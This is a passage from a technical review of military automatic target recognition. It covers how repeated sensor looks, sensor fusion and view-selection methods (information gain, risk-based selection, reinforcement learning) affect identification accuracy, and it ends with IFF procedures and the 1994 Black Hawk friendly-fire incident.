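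An older military experiment, reported in Thompson's *Verification of a Decision Level Fusion Algorithm Using a Proven ATR System* (2006), had a similar result. Thompson ran radar images through recognition software already in use on surveillance aircraft. In his scenario, two fighters each look at a vehicle from 50 kilometres and again from 30. After each look, the system updates its estimate of the vehicle's type using a table of how often the software gives each label to each type. Correct identifications rose by nearly 18 percent between the first look and the fourth, but the final rate was still lower than the software achieved with single looks from 30 kilometres. Thompson explains that the method is designed to make its labels reliable, which sometimes means it names fewer vehicles correctly.

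Tests can also overstate the gain by using more varied views than a real sensor would get. Brient and colleagues built their sequences from nonconsecutive radar profiles so that the training and test data would cover similar angles. They note that successive angles on a real ship's track are more alike. Their improvement from using sequences may therefore be larger than a single pass would give.

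Extra looks can also lower the quality of each one. *When Weak Reports Matter* (2026), on detecting drones with several radio receivers, points out that if total bandwidth and power are fixed, each added receiver leaves less for the others. Adding receivers therefore doesn't necessarily increase the number of drones found.

### Looks that share their errors

Suppose each look is right 80 percent of the time, and the system takes three and goes with the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

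0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If all three looks share the same source of error, they are always right or wrong together, so the majority is right 80 percent of the time, the same as a single look.

The system's reported confidence is a bigger problem. Suppose two identities are equally probable and all three looks agree. A system that treats their errors as independent multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4 for each look, which gives 64 to 1, or 98.5 percent. If the looks share their error, the correct figure is still 80 percent. A commander who requires 95 percent confidence would then get a declaration that is wrong one time in five.

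The correct rule for two looks is

P(z₁, z₂ | k) = P(z₁ | k) × P(z₂ | z₁, k)

The last factor is the probability of the second report given the identity and the first report. When the looks share every error, the second report always repeats the first, so this factor is 1 for both identities and the second report does not change the belief. To use the rule, engineers need data on pairs of looks at the same object, because this probability cannot be calculated from the accuracy of single looks alone.

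In most real cases, errors are neither fully independent from look to look nor the same on every look. Suppose the software always misreads one vehicle in ten, perhaps because of an unusual paint scheme, and makes independent errors on the rest. If a single look is right 80 percent of the time overall, the majority of three looks is right 87 percent of the time, and no number of looks can raise accuracy above 90 percent.

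For a system that averages scores, as SHARP first did, statistics offers a simple guide. If the errors in n scores all have the same variance and each pair has correlation ρ, the average is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent scores. With a correlation of 0.5, ten looks are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth less than two.

Ressler and colleagues dealt with correlation between looks by spacing them out. For a vehicle-sized object and their radar frequency, the pattern of echoes changes when the viewing angle shifts by about 0.3 degrees, which takes roughly 100 metres of sideways flight at a range of 20 kilometres. A second profile taken after a smaller shift should not count as new evidence. But spacing removes only the errors that come from the echo pattern. A vehicle carrying equipment that the templates lack may match them badly from every side.

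Mindrup (2005), in *An Investigation of the Effects of Correlation and Autocorrelation in Classifier Fusion*, a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, studied correlation in systems that can refuse to declare. He simulated hostile and friendly objects and had two classifiers, representing two sensors, assess them. One method combined the classifiers' labels by simple rules, such as "hostile only if both classifiers indicate hostile", and assumed that their errors were independent. The other was a neural network that took the classifiers' probabilities as input and did not assume independence. Mindrup's scoring penalized both errors and refusals.

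When he raised the correlation between the two classifiers' data from 0 to 0.9, the network often refused more cases. In one large run, its cost rose from 0.66 to 0.83, while the simple rules' cost stayed at 0.95. The network still had the lower cost in most of his problems, but in one the rules had a slightly lower cost at high correlation. A third method, which had to give a final answer every time, did much worse. In the problem that included the large run, its average cost was 2.05, compared with 0.92 for the rules and 0.72 for the network.

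The rules' steady cost does not mean it is safe to assume independence when updating beliefs. The rules only turn a pair of labels into a decision, without multiplying probabilities over many looks, so false confidence has little chance to build up. The data were also simulated, and Mindrup suggested repeating the work with real measurements.

The simulated version of Thompson's experiment predicted results nearly 10 percent better than those from measured images. He attributed most of the difference to the simulated recogniser, which drew its errors at random from a table for each broad range of angles. The real software made more errors at some angles within those ranges than at others.

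### Vehicles outside the library and decoys

More looks do not help a system whose library does not include the target's type. Suppose the library holds three types, one of them the T-72, and the vehicle is an armoured recovery vehicle, which is none of the three. It looks somewhat more like a T-72 than like the others, so each report is twice as probable for a T-72 as for either alternative. Starting from equal probabilities, the probability the system assigns to T-72 reaches 50 percent after one look, 94 percent after five and 99.8 percent after ten. This can happen even if the looks are independent.

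An "unknown" option helps if poor matches can raise its probability, as they do in SHARP. Thompson tested a version of this option with two vehicle types that the recognition software had no templates for. The software correctly rejected 5 percent of these vehicles on the first look and 55 percent when four looks were combined.

The improvement depended on knowing how often the software made each kind of error. From the side, the software labelled these two types "BTR-70", a wheeled troop carrier, 96 percent of the time at the longer range and 91 percent at the shorter. A system that trusted the label would have grown more certain of the wrong answer with every look. Thompson's table of error rates included these mistakes, so the system could give the label almost no weight. Even if the software labelled every real BTR-70 correctly from the side, the label would be only 1.04 times as probable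 for a real BTR-70 as for one of these two types at long range.

But the table came from other images of the same two vehicle types, so the test does not show how well the method would reject a type that nobody had prepared for. Even with this method, fewer than 70 percent of the vehicles that the system called a BTR-70 after four looks were expected to be one.

A library can also have gaps at particular viewing angles. When Shaya trained networks without images of some vehicles within 45 degrees of the test angle, the networks mislabeled 89.5 percent of those vehicles as types that did have training images at that angle. With a gap of 15 degrees, the figure was 26.4 percent. More looks from the same height would probably repeat these errors, but climbing or descending to an angle that the library covers could remove many of them. Shaya points out that the viewing angle is always available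 to the system, so it can calculate the gap for each type before accepting a label.

Repeated looks with one type of sensor can't distinguish a target from a decoy that looks identical to that sensor. Suppose one in ten tank-shaped objects in an area is a dummy that looks exactly like a tank in visible light. More photographs can rule out trucks and bulldozers, but they can't raise the probability that an object is a real tank above 90 percent, because a tank and a dummy look the same in every image. Now suppose an infrared camera detects a warm engine in 80 percent of real tanks and 10 percent of dummies. Detecting one would raise the probability to 98.6 percent. Failing to detect one would lower it only to 67 percent, because a real tank may have been parked for hours.

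Nor will a new angle always expose a deception. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates attacks on radar recognition that are meant to work from many directions.

### Errors that stay with the scene or the sensor

A smeared camera window or miscalibrated detector affects every image from that sensor. Flying round the vehicle changes the view but does not remove the fault. A second camera would solve the problem, even if it is the same type, as long as it does not have the same fault.

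The ground around a parked vehicle can mislead the system in the same persistent way. Shaya trained networks on vehicles in two simple scenes and tested them in three cluttered ones, where they correctly identified only 22.8 percent of vehicles. Blanking out the ground in both training and test images raised accuracy to 30.8 percent. A drone that circles a parked vehicle photographs much the same ground each time, so the system may repeat its error. Removing the ground from the image is a better remedy than another look, but only a partial one, because the networks still failed to identify most vehicles correctly.

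Heading errors can persist too. SHARP only uses templates within five degrees of the tracker's heading estimate. Brient and colleagues estimated ships' headings from their movement, and in the worst tenth of track segments the error was around 11 or 12 degrees. An error of that size in SHARP would exclude the correct template on every look until the tracker corrected its estimate.

### Looks credited to the wrong object

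All of these calculations assume that the looks show the same object. SHARP stores its beliefs under a track number, and Ressler and colleagues call correct association from look to look "crucial". They say trackers confuse vehicles when several cross an intersection, when traffic is heavy, when the line of sight is blocked, or when there is a long gap while the aircraft turns round.

If a tank and a truck pass at a crossroads and the tracker swaps them, it attaches the tank's history to the truck. Suppose the system was 95 percent sure of the tank, and each new look is 90 percent accurate. One correct look at the truck would lower the system's confidence that it is a tank to 68 percent, and a second would lower it to 19 percent. Further looks can therefore correct the error, but only if the system has not already declared the target's identity.

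A more cautious system would give a new look less weight when it is unsure that the look shows the same vehicle. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that it does, and that any other vehicle would produce either report equally often. A "hostile" report then has probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 if the target is hostile, and 0.18 if it is not. The report multiplies the odds that the target is hostile by 4.6, compared with 9 if the match were certain.

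Identification can help the tracker in return, since a vehicle that looked like a tank before the crossroads should still look like one after it. But the reasoning becomes circular if the system assigns a look to the tank's track because it resembles a tank, and then counts the same resemblance as new evidence that the vehicle is a tank.

The problem also arises when one platform passes a target to another. *PATH* (2026) describes a method in which one drone sends another the target's location, and reports tests among objects that look alike. The second drone made the right choice in 96 percent of 350 video frames, but the target was in view in 317 of them. In the other 33 frames, the drone accepted a wrong object seven times, or 21 percent of the time. That error rate is more relevant to a revisit after a long gap, when the vehicle may have driven away.

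### When a different kind of sensor helps

A second type of sensor helps most when it measures something the first cannot. *ISAC and Vision Fusion for Fine-Grained Low-Altitude Target Recognition* (2026) combines camera images with radar measurements of rotor and wing movement, using simulated data for five drone models and five bird species. A drone's rotors produce a regular pattern that differs between models, while flapping wings produce a slower, less regular one.

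Two sensors together can identify an object even when each one's first choice is wrong. Suppose a drone is equally likely to be model A, B or C. A and B have similar shapes, so the camera gives the three models probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. B and C have similar rotors, so the radar gives 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. If the sensors' errors are independent, multiplying each model's two probabilities and rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives B a probability of 0.80.

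Analyzing the same kind of data with more algorithms tends to improve identification less than adding a different kind of sensor. In *Predicted Radar/Optical Feature Fusion Gains For Target Identification*, Kahler and Blasch collected published results to check a model of sensor fusion. In one experiment, four recognition algorithms for infrared images were right 75 percent of the time on average, and combining them raised this to 81 percent, compared with the model's prediction of 95 percent. In another, infrared alone was right 58 percent of the time and radar alone 40 percent, but combining them raised accuracy to 78 percent. The experiments used different data and methods, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that algorithms working from the same images share many of their errors.

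The second sensor also has to work in the conditions where the first one failed. Kahler and Blasch note that visible-light cameras depend on the time of day, while infrared works at night. Both lose detail with distance and in bad weather, so switching from visible light to infrared helps in darkness but may not help in fog. Imaging radar works through weather and keeps its resolution at long range, though it has to transmit. Another option is to intercept the target's radio signals. *A2A-UAV* (2026), a dataset of drones recorded by other drones, includes radio signals because they carry information about a drone's type that does not depend on its appearance. That would help distinguish two similar-looking drones, unless the target is not transmitting.

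Switching sensors does not fix a gap in the library. A vehicle missing from the camera's library is probably missing from the radar's too, so the second sensor needs its own "unknown" option.

A second modality can also make association harder, because the system has to match two images that may have little in common. Assuming perfect alignment, Kahler and Blasch's model predicts 93 percent correct identification for radar, visible and infrared imaging combined, compared with 70 percent for the best single sensor. Accuracy in the model is proportional to alignment quality, so the predicted gain disappears when alignment is 75 percent of perfect.

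## How does a system choose the next view or sensor?

In most of the experiments described so far, the system took whatever look came next, such as the next radar profile along an aircraft's flight path. A closed-loop ATR system instead chooses each look by predicting what the available ones might show, scoring them and taking the best. It then updates its estimate of the target's identity and repeats the process until it has reason to stop. *Active Visual Perception* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of active sensing from collecting views by routine. A drone that always flies the same circle round a vehicle gets many views of it, but active sensing requires it to choose positions at least partly for the evidence they should provide.

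### Information gain

Many methods score a look by how much uncertainty it should remove. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the belief:

H(b) = −Σₖ b(k) log₂ b(k)

Entropy is zero when the system is certain. Two equally probable identities give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. The information gain of a look a is the expected fall in entropy:

IG(a) = H(b) − Σ_z P(z | a) H(b_z)

The average covers all the reports the look might produce, as in the value-of-information calculation. A greedy system takes the look with the largest gain and does not plan beyond it.

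Kastella and Musick (1996), in *The Search for Optimal Sensor Management*, tested this policy under the name of discrimination gain. Discrimination measures how far the current belief b has moved from some reference belief b₀:

L(b) = Σₖ b(k) log [b(k) / b₀(k)]

The discrimination gain is the expected rise in L from one more look. It does not depend on the choice of b₀, because the average of the possible new beliefs always equals the current belief. The terms containing b₀ therefore cancel, and the discrimination gain equals the information gain.

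In the main simulation, one sensor searched 100 cells for a single faint target. Each measurement had a 69 percent chance of detecting the target if it was in the cell and a 31 percent chance of a false alarm if the cell was empty. Direct search measured the cells in turn. An alert/confirm policy did the same but measured a cell again after a detection. An index policy always measured the cell most likely to hold the target. An earlier proof had shown that the index policy was the best one for this exact problem.

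The index policy performed best, with discrimination gain a close second. Both performed about as well as direct search did with a signal four times stronger. The index policy spent 24 percent of its measurements on the target's cell, and discrimination gain spent 19 percent. Alert/confirm spent just over 1 percent there, hardly more than direct search, because it left each cell before determining what was in it.

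With five targets, however, the index policy found one and kept measuring it. Discrimination gain switched to other cells, since measuring a nearly certain cell again adds little information. Kastella and Musick also compared discrimination gain with Wald's sequential test, applied to each cell separately. Wald's test needed slightly fewer measurements when the average was two per cell or less, and discrimination gain needed slightly fewer above that. The figures for Wald's test came from a formula instead of a simulation.

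A second simulation was closer to target identification. It had 20 targets of two classes and two sensors, one that detected targets but couldn't tell the classes apart and one that separated the classes but was poor at detection. When choosing by discrimination gain, the system used only the detection sensor at first, and hardly ever used the classification sensor on an empty cell. This order came from the formula rather than a programmed rule, because the classification sensor adds little information until a cell probably contains a target.

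Eighteen of the targets belonged to one class, so the system at first often mistook the two rare targets for common ones. It needed several looks with the second sensor to correct this.

Kastella and Musick also tried choosing the measurement that most raised the probability of labelling every cell correctly, which seems closer to the real aim. Progress stopped after about three measurements per cell, because no single measurement could then change a cell's most probable label. Every option scored zero, so the system picked sensors at random. The one-look rule had the same fault in the earlier example, where it stopped at a probability of 0.21 although two more looks could have changed the decision. Information gain avoids this problem because it gives a positive score to a measurement that is expected to shift the probabilities, even if that measurement alone can't change the decision.

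### When the most informative look is the wrong one

Information gain has a different weakness because it counts every distinction between identities, even those that don't affect the decision. Suppose both armies in an area use T-72 tanks and BTR-70 wheeled carriers. A system viewing a vehicle through haze assigns a probability of 0.40 to an enemy T-72, 0.40 to an enemy BTR-70, and 0.10 to each of the friendly versions. As before, the loss is 100 for declaring a friendly vehicle hostile and 30 for missing a hostile one. Without another look, the system would declare the vehicle hostile, with an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20.

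The system can make one of three observations, each requiring the same resources. A side view shows without error whether the vehicle has wheels or tracks. A transponder query gets a reply from half of all friendly vehicles and from no enemy ones. A close view of the markings correctly identifies the vehicle as friendly or enemy 80 percent of the time.

| Look | Information gain (bits) | Expected cost of mistakes afterwards | Saving |
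|---|---|---|---|
| Side view | 1.00 | 20 | 0 |
| Transponder query | 0.27 | 10 | 10 |
| View of markings | 0.18 | 8.8 | 11.2 |

Ranking by information gives the exact reverse of ranking by saving. The side view determines the vehicle's type but leaves the probability that the vehicle is hostile at 0.80.

If the system counted only information about whether the vehicle is friendly or hostile, it would reject the side view but still rank the query above the markings. A reply to the query removes all uncertainty about whether the vehicle is friendly, which raises the query's expected information gain. But half of the friendly vehicles don't reply, and the system would declare them hostile. Viewing the markings leads to that mistake with only a fifth of friendly vehicles. It also makes the system miss a fifth of the hostile ones, but that mistake is less serious. If the loss from missing a hostile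 vehicle were 60 instead of 30, the query would reduce the expected loss by 10 and the markings by only 6.4, while the information gains would stay the same.

### Putting costs into the choice

Risk-based selection chooses the look that most reduces the expected loss from mistakes, so it maximises the value of information. Martin applied it to a sensor that can watch only one vehicle at a time in *Risk-Based Sensor Resource Management for Field of View Constrained Sensors*. The calculation includes the chance of losing track of a vehicle, because the sensor can't identify a vehicle it has lost.

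Martin simulated ten manoeuvring vehicles, three of them important, and a sensor that took one look every two seconds and classified vehicles with 80 percent accuracy. Martin weighted dismissing an important vehicle 30 times as heavily as the opposite mistake. Over 50 runs, risk-based selection kept the median position error under 17 metres for all three important vehicles. It neglected the other seven, and for five of them the median error exceeded 1,600 metres.

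Looking at each vehicle in turn lost one of the three important ones, and so did choosing the look that most improved the position estimates. The second method measured only information about position, so the experiment doesn't show that weighing costs is better than an information measure that also covers identity.

Schöpe, Driessen and Yarovoy (2022), in *Optimal Threat-Based Radar Resource Management for Multitarget Joint Tracking and Classification*, object to fixed error costs because they cannot easily represent the risk in every situation. Their radar has a limited budget of time or energy to divide among its targets. It chooses an action aₙ for each target n to

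minimise Σₙ c(aₙ, sₙ), subject to Σₙ τₙ(aₙ) ≤ τ_max

where sₙ is the target's state, τₙ the share of the budget that the action uses, and τ_max the whole budget. The cost c comes from the variance of the threat that the target poses, given what the radar knows of its position and class. A single cost function therefore covers tracking and classification, and nobody has to set weights between them.

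An aircraft that could be an airliner or a bomber has a high threat variance. If it could be either of two equally dangerous bombers, the variance is low, so telling them apart is a low priority for the radar. This avoids the fault of the side view in the example above. Schöpe and colleagues don't claim that their cost function is the best one, and they expect a practical version to need close work with the radar's users. Their method replaces a table of error costs with a definition of threat, which also depends on judgement.

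Bell, Kreucher and Rangaswamy, in *An Evaluation of Task and Information Driven Approaches for Radar Resource Allocation*, compared the two ways of scoring in 2021. They simulated an airborne radar that had 10 milliseconds in every 100 for following three aircraft. The task-based version maximised

U = Σₘ wₘ Uₘ

where Uₘ runs from 0 to 1 and shows how well the radar meets the user's requirement for task m, and wₘ is the weight of that task. The information-based version maximised expected information gain and needed neither requirements nor weights.

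When the radar only had to track, the information-based and task-based versions had similar position errors but divided the radar's time differently. The information-based version usually gave two aircraft 5 milliseconds each and skipped the third. The task-based version usually gave one aircraft 5 milliseconds and the others 2.5 each. At the start, when the position estimates were already accurate enough, the task-based version took no measurements, while the information-based version kept measuring.

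Bell and colleagues tested classification with the information measure alone, so their comparison does not show which approach identifies targets better. The radar could choose classification looks of 1, 2.5 or 5 milliseconds, which were right 30, 60 and 75 percent of the time. It typically took one 2.5-millisecond look and two 5-millisecond looks. If all three agreed, it stopped classifying that aircraft; otherwise it took two more. This resembles a sequential test, although the radar had no preset threshold for stopping. It presumably stopped because, once the class was nearly certain, tracking would provide more information than another classification look.

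### Planning several looks ahead

Machine-learning researchers study a general version of this problem called active feature acquisition. A program buys facts about a case one at a time, such as medical tests for a patient, and then makes a prediction. Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, give the usual aim as minimising the average of

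loss from the final answer + α × total price of the facts

where α sets how heavily the price counts.

They sort the methods into four groups. Some account for the price of each fact in a decision tree, which sets out a branching sequence of questions in advance. Model-based methods predict what each unseen fact might be and calculate from those predictions, as all the sensor methods above do. Model-free methods make no such predictions and learn from simulated cases which fact to obtain next. Hybrid methods use predictions to aid that learning.

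The survey also shows how information gain relates to decision costs. Suppose the loss from an answer is −log of the probability that the system gave to the truth. The lowest expected loss is then the entropy of the belief, and a system that looks one step ahead should score each look by

IG(a) − α c(a)

where c(a) is the price of the look. Information gain therefore suits a system that reports probabilities for somebody else to use. A system that has to choose between declaring and withholding needs the actual costs of those mistakes.

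Either score can lead to a poor choice if the system plans only one step ahead. Suppose that a vehicle's markings are visible from just one of eight positions, and the vehicle's heading is unknown. A radar look would reveal the heading but nothing about the identity, so its one-step score is zero and the system never takes it. The system instead tries the positions one by one and needs 4.5 looks on average to see the markings, whereas finding the heading first would take two looks, including the radar look.

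Exact planning over many looks is too slow for all but small problems, as the earlier equation for V(b) showed. Aronsson and colleagues describe a shortcut that scores whole sets of looks, as if the system had to commit to the set in advance:

max over sets O of [ IG(O) − α c(O) ]

IG(O) is the information gain from all the looks in O together. The system takes one look from the best set, updates its belief and recalculates. This finds useful combinations. For example, a camera image gives a vehicle's apparent size and a laser gives its distance, and together they give its real length. But the shortcut still misses the value of the heading, because that value comes from choosing the second look after seeing the result of the first.

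How much a system gains by changing its plan after each report depends on the number of possible identities. *Active Classification* (Hollinger, Mitra and Sukhatme, 2011) constructs a case with N types in which an adaptive plan takes log₂ N looks and a fixed list takes N − 1. With eight types, the adaptive plan takes three looks and the fixed list takes seven. In the paper's two-type cases, adapting brought little or no benefit. A system that only separates friend from foe might therefore do nearly as well with a good fixed order of looks, if it can stop early.

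If errors are independent between looks and travel is ignored, a fixed list of looks chosen greedily is guaranteed to provide at least 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of the information in the best list of the same length. The guarantee doesn't extend to a system that changes its plan after noisy reports.

Hollinger and colleagues tested their method on sonar images of an explosive device on a ship's hull. The method, which chooses views by expected information, needed 8 views to find 15 correct pixels of the device, while a random order needed 38. They counted pixels rather than correct identifications, and a random order is a weak baseline.

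Aronsson and colleagues report that, on commonly used datasets, recent one-step methods often do better than methods that plan ahead, including reinforcement learning. Methods that plan ahead do better on artificial datasets that researchers built to require planning. Nobody seems to have established which kind of dataset military target data resemble, but cases like the hidden markings suggest that planning would help at least some of the time.

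### Policies learned in advance

With reinforcement learning, the slow part of the planning happens before the mission. A program works through many simulated cases, and training adjusts its policy towards choices that earned more reward. In the field, the program uses the policy to make a choice based on the current situation in a single quick calculation.

Park and Shin used this method for the sonar system mentioned earlier, in *A Hybrid Model-Based and Model-Free Framework for Active Multi-View Viewpoint Optimization*. An underwater vehicle can move to any of eight evenly spaced positions around an object, or stop and name it. The policy receives the current belief, the vehicle's position, a record of the positions already visited, and an estimate of how far the viewing angle has just changed. The reward at each step of training is

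R = R_class − λ₁ × distance moved − λ₂ + [H(b) − H(b′)]

R_class rewards a correct and confident final answer, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the penalties for movement and for each extra look. The last term is the fall in entropy from the old belief b to the new belief b′. It rewards the program for useful looks, so the program doesn't have to learn from the final answer alone.

Park and Shin compared their policy with a planner that searches possible futures during the mission and with plain reinforcement learning that keeps no explicit belief.

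| Method | Final accuracy | Average steps to reach 90% accuracy | Time per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning during the mission | 0.934 | 1.63 | 70 ms |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.974 | 0.40 | 0.7 ms |
| Learned policy with belief and information reward | 0.990 | 0.34 | 0.6 ms |

With a correct model and enough time, no policy can earn more reward on average than an exact planner, so this planner's low accuracy must come from approximations or errors in its model rather than from planning itself. The time saved matters less for an underwater vehicle, which takes far longer than 70 milliseconds to reach its next position, than it would for a radar that can redirect its beam almost instantly.

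Park and Shin's test was fairly easy. They used images of debris on a turntable, recorded under controlled conditions, and added random obstructions and jitter. An average of 0.34 steps suggests that the first view was often enough. They also did not test a simpler baseline, a vehicle that just moves to the next position each time. Li and colleagues warn that good final accuracy alone cannot show that choosing the views helped. Without the baseline, the results show which of three methods did best but not how much choosing the views contributed.

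The belief update needs care in any military version. Bayes' rule requires P(z | k), the probability of the image given the type, but a neural network outputs P(k | z), the probability of the type given the image. The two are proportional if all types are equally common, so Park and Shin multiply the network's outputs from view to view. This compounds any overconfidence. Suppose there are two types, and the network assigns 0.9 to answers that are right only 70 percent of the time. After two agreeing views with independent errors, the system's belief would be 0.99 when it should be 0.84. The system would then stop sensing too early, and the information reward would have trained it to prefer views that produce such confident outputs.

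The method is model-free by Aronsson and colleagues' definition because it never predicts what an unseen view will show, although the paper's title calls it a hybrid. It could therefore need retraining for a new type of sensor or target. In a model-based system, engineers could add the new sensor's error rates without changing the rest of the method.

### Keeping every candidate within reach

A platform that moves to get a better view also changes where it can go next. Suppose a drone with limited fuel must identify its target among four detected objects. If it flies to the wrong one for a close look, it may not have enough fuel left to reach the right one.

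Deferred-decision trajectory optimisation plans a separate path to each candidate and keeps those paths identical for as long as possible. The drone follows the shared part and has to commit only where the paths separate. Earlier versions assumed that the target's identity would become known along the way, whatever route the drone took. Siahkali, Hou and Gupta (2026), in *Active Sensing and Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization for Robust Target Identification*, add a reason to fly where the measurements are better. Their planner minimises

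(steps for which the paths are separate) + w Σₜ ρᵗ⁻¹ Σⱼ b(j) φ(dₜ(j))

subject to the fuel limit and the requirement that every candidate still under consideration stays reachable. Here dₜ(j) is the drone's distance from candidate j at step t, and b(j) is the current probability that j is the target. The function φ is usually the distance or its square. The weight w sets how much the sensing term matters, and ρ, which is below 1, makes early steps count more. Distance serves as a substitute for information gain, because measurements in this model get weaker and noisier with range and distance is much easier to optimise.

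In each simulation, a small drone had four candidates and 20 time steps, and could measure one candidate per step. Each method ran 100 times. The table gives the results when the drone replanned as it flew.

| Sensing term | Average step at which it had to commit | Information gathered | Correct identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 0.8 | 33% |
| Squared distance | 14.7 | 2.1 | 58% |
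| Distance | 14.2 | 3.3 | 55% |
| Closer match to measurement quality | 7.9 | 4.0 | 38% |

The version in the last row gathered the most information but identified the target little better than the version with no sensing term. It flew so directly towards informative positions that the paths had to separate after about eight steps, before the belief had settled. This is the same problem as in the three-look example, except that here the drone loses time gathering the information.

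These results are all modest. Guessing among four candidates would be right 25 percent of the time, and even the best version gave the true target an average probability of only 0.34 when it committed to a target. When the drone planned only once, at the start, the squared-distance version was right 37 percent of the time, and the version with no sensing term was right 35 percent of the time. Most of the benefit therefore came from replanning with new measurements. Calculating that single plan took about 18 seconds, which could be too slow for a real drone.

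These simulations assume a known formula for the measurement errors. Siahkali and colleagues also tested a version without one, using conformal prediction, which compares each new measurement with a stored set of measurements of real targets. The software first gives the measurement a score s for how unlike a target it looks. If n stored scores come from a similar distance, the candidate gets

p = (1 + number of stored scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

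A small p means that few real targets have looked as unlike a target as this candidate does. The software combines the p values from successive measurements and drops a candidate when the combined value is 0.1 or lower.

At any one time chosen in advance, the set of remaining candidates is guaranteed to include the true target with a probability of at least 90 percent. This requires new measurements to be statistically like the stored ones, which would be hard to achieve for enemy vehicles, since the simulation used 6,000 stored scores for each of eight distance bands. It also requires measurements at different times to be independent once the path is known, which is doubtful when earlier measurements help to decide the path.

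The guarantee covers the main set, but not the system's final choice from it or the backup set that the planner uses when it cannot find a path for the main one. The software never restores a candidate it has removed from the backup set, so one misleading measurement can permanently eliminate the true target. In the simulation, the drone reached the true target in 61 percent of runs with the squared-distance term and 53 percent without it. The backup set held an average of 1.06 candidates when the drone committed, which suggests that the set had often lost the true target by then. Halving the cutoff to 0.05, which keeps candidates for longer, raised the success rate to 71 percent.

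### Moving closer to check

Next-best-view planning is the robotics term for choosing the next camera position. Vianello, Morilla-Cabello and colleagues (2026), in *SkySearcher*, apply it to a drone that searches for an object described in words, such as a bicycle on a driveway. The drone carries a small vision-language model, a neural network that handles both images and text. It scores each possible viewpoint w by

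J(w) = IG(w) − γ × distance to w

where γ sets the penalty for travel. The information term gives credit for seeing new ground, for seeing places where the object is likely to be, and for seeing those places again from a new direction. The credit for a new direction is proportional to

½ (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the smallest angle between the new view and any earlier view of that place. A repeat of an old view earns nothing, and a view from the opposite side earns the most.

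When the model reports the object, the drone stops searching and flies towards it in short steps, and the model checks at each step whether the object is still there. If the model no longer detects it, the drone returns to its earlier position and avoids that location from then on. In one run, the model misidentified a truck's tyres as a bicycle from a distance and corrected the error when the drone came closer.

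In 107 simulated searches, the drone found the object 81 percent of the time, compared with 22.5 percent for the best rival method. Vianello and colleagues also removed parts of the score to see what each contributed, evidence that the sonar study lacks. Without the credit for seeing likely places again from new directions, the success rate fell to 54 percent. They did not run the search without the closer check, so the results don't show how many mistakes that check prevented. In the only real flight, which covered 22 by 20 metres, a human pilot flew the drone to the viewpoints that the software chose.

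A military system could detect objects from a distance and then look closer in the same way, but the rule for rejected objects would need to change. Under the current rule, if the model wrongly rejects the real target once, the drone will avoid looking there again. The same model also judges both the distant and the close view, so a decoy that still looks real at close range would pass.

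## How do armed forces gather further evidence on a target, and where has this failed?

Crews in combat mostly follow procedures that put quick, safe checks before slow, dangerous ones, rather than calculating which check to make next, as the planning methods described so far do. For an unknown aircraft, they usually start with a transponder query. They then consider its flight path, its radio and radar emissions and its radar signature, and finally look at it through a camera or from another aircraft. A warship's crew runs several of these checks at once, and the order depends on which sensors are available.

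Crews stop gathering evidence when the answer seems clear or time runs out, so the first few checks often determine the identification. If crews always gathered all the evidence, the order of the checks would not matter, because Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities and a product is the same in any order.

### From transponder query to visual inspection

The transponder query is called identification friend or foe (IFF). Western forces change the codes at set times. US cruisers with Aegis, the Navy's system for controlling radar and missiles, send the query automatically before any launch. According to Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an essay by the retired cruiser captain Kevin Eyer, these cruisers can't fire at an aircraft that gives a valid reply in the encrypted Mode 5.

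The lack of a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query proves much less than a valid reply does. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) lists wrong codes and equipment faults as possible causes, and explains that a failed query is not enough to justify opening fire. The fault may also be in the equipment that sent the query. Peri (2001) writes in *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion* that IFF is inadequate for identifying neutral aircraft, enemies who use deception, and friendly aircraft with damaged equipment.

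Civilian ships broadcast their identity through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists to prevent collisions. Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes how a warship can use these broadcasts. The warship's software reads the three-digit country code in each broadcast and looks up which side that country is on. It takes the ship's civil or military status from a list or from the ship type given in the message. But a crew can easily broadcast false data. If no signal arrives, the ship may have no transponder, its crew may have switched it off, or interference may have blocked the signal.

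Armed forces can compare an aircraft's flight path with what they expect of friendly and civilian aircraft. Friendly aircraft have assigned missions and agreed corridors for returning to their ships or bases, while airliners follow published airways. An aircraft outside these routes may be hostile, but it may also be damaged, lost or avoiding a storm, and an enemy aircraft can also fly along an airway.

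Ships and aircraft also listen for radar and radio transmissions, which they can do without revealing themselves. As Peri explains, the receiver measures properties such as the frequency and the length and spacing of the pulses. It compares them with a library and returns a list of possible transmitters, each with a probability. A database then lists the aircraft or ships that carry each one. Several types may carry the same radar, so even a certain match may not identify the type of aircraft or ship. The receiver may also pick up nothing because the target has turned its radar off, as attackers often do.

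Besides the range profiles described earlier, a radar can measure how the turning blades of a jet engine modulate the echo, which helps to identify the engine. This works only from angles at which the blades are exposed to the radar. Peri lists viewing angle and blocking terrain among the limits on such sensors. If a signature matches no known type, the cause may therefore be a bad angle rather than an unfamiliar aircraft.

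Visual inspection usually comes last because somebody has to get close to the target. The Aviationist describes it as the standard procedure in Western air forces when other means can't establish an aircraft's identity. It can reveal markings and weapons, but it is limited by darkness, cloud, distance and the pilot's expectations.

In April 1994, two US F-15 pilots patrolling northern Iraq flew past two helicopters to inspect them, but mistook them for Iraqi Hinds and shot both down, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were US Black Hawks with external fuel tanks, which made them look more like Hinds. About eight minutes passed between the first radar contact and the shots. The helicopters had been answering one type of IFF query with the wrong code for the area. A US radar aircraft responsible for warning and control was flying nearby, and the pilots might have caught their mistake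 if they had asked its crew directly about friendly helicopters or made a slower pass.

### Passing a target from one sensor to another

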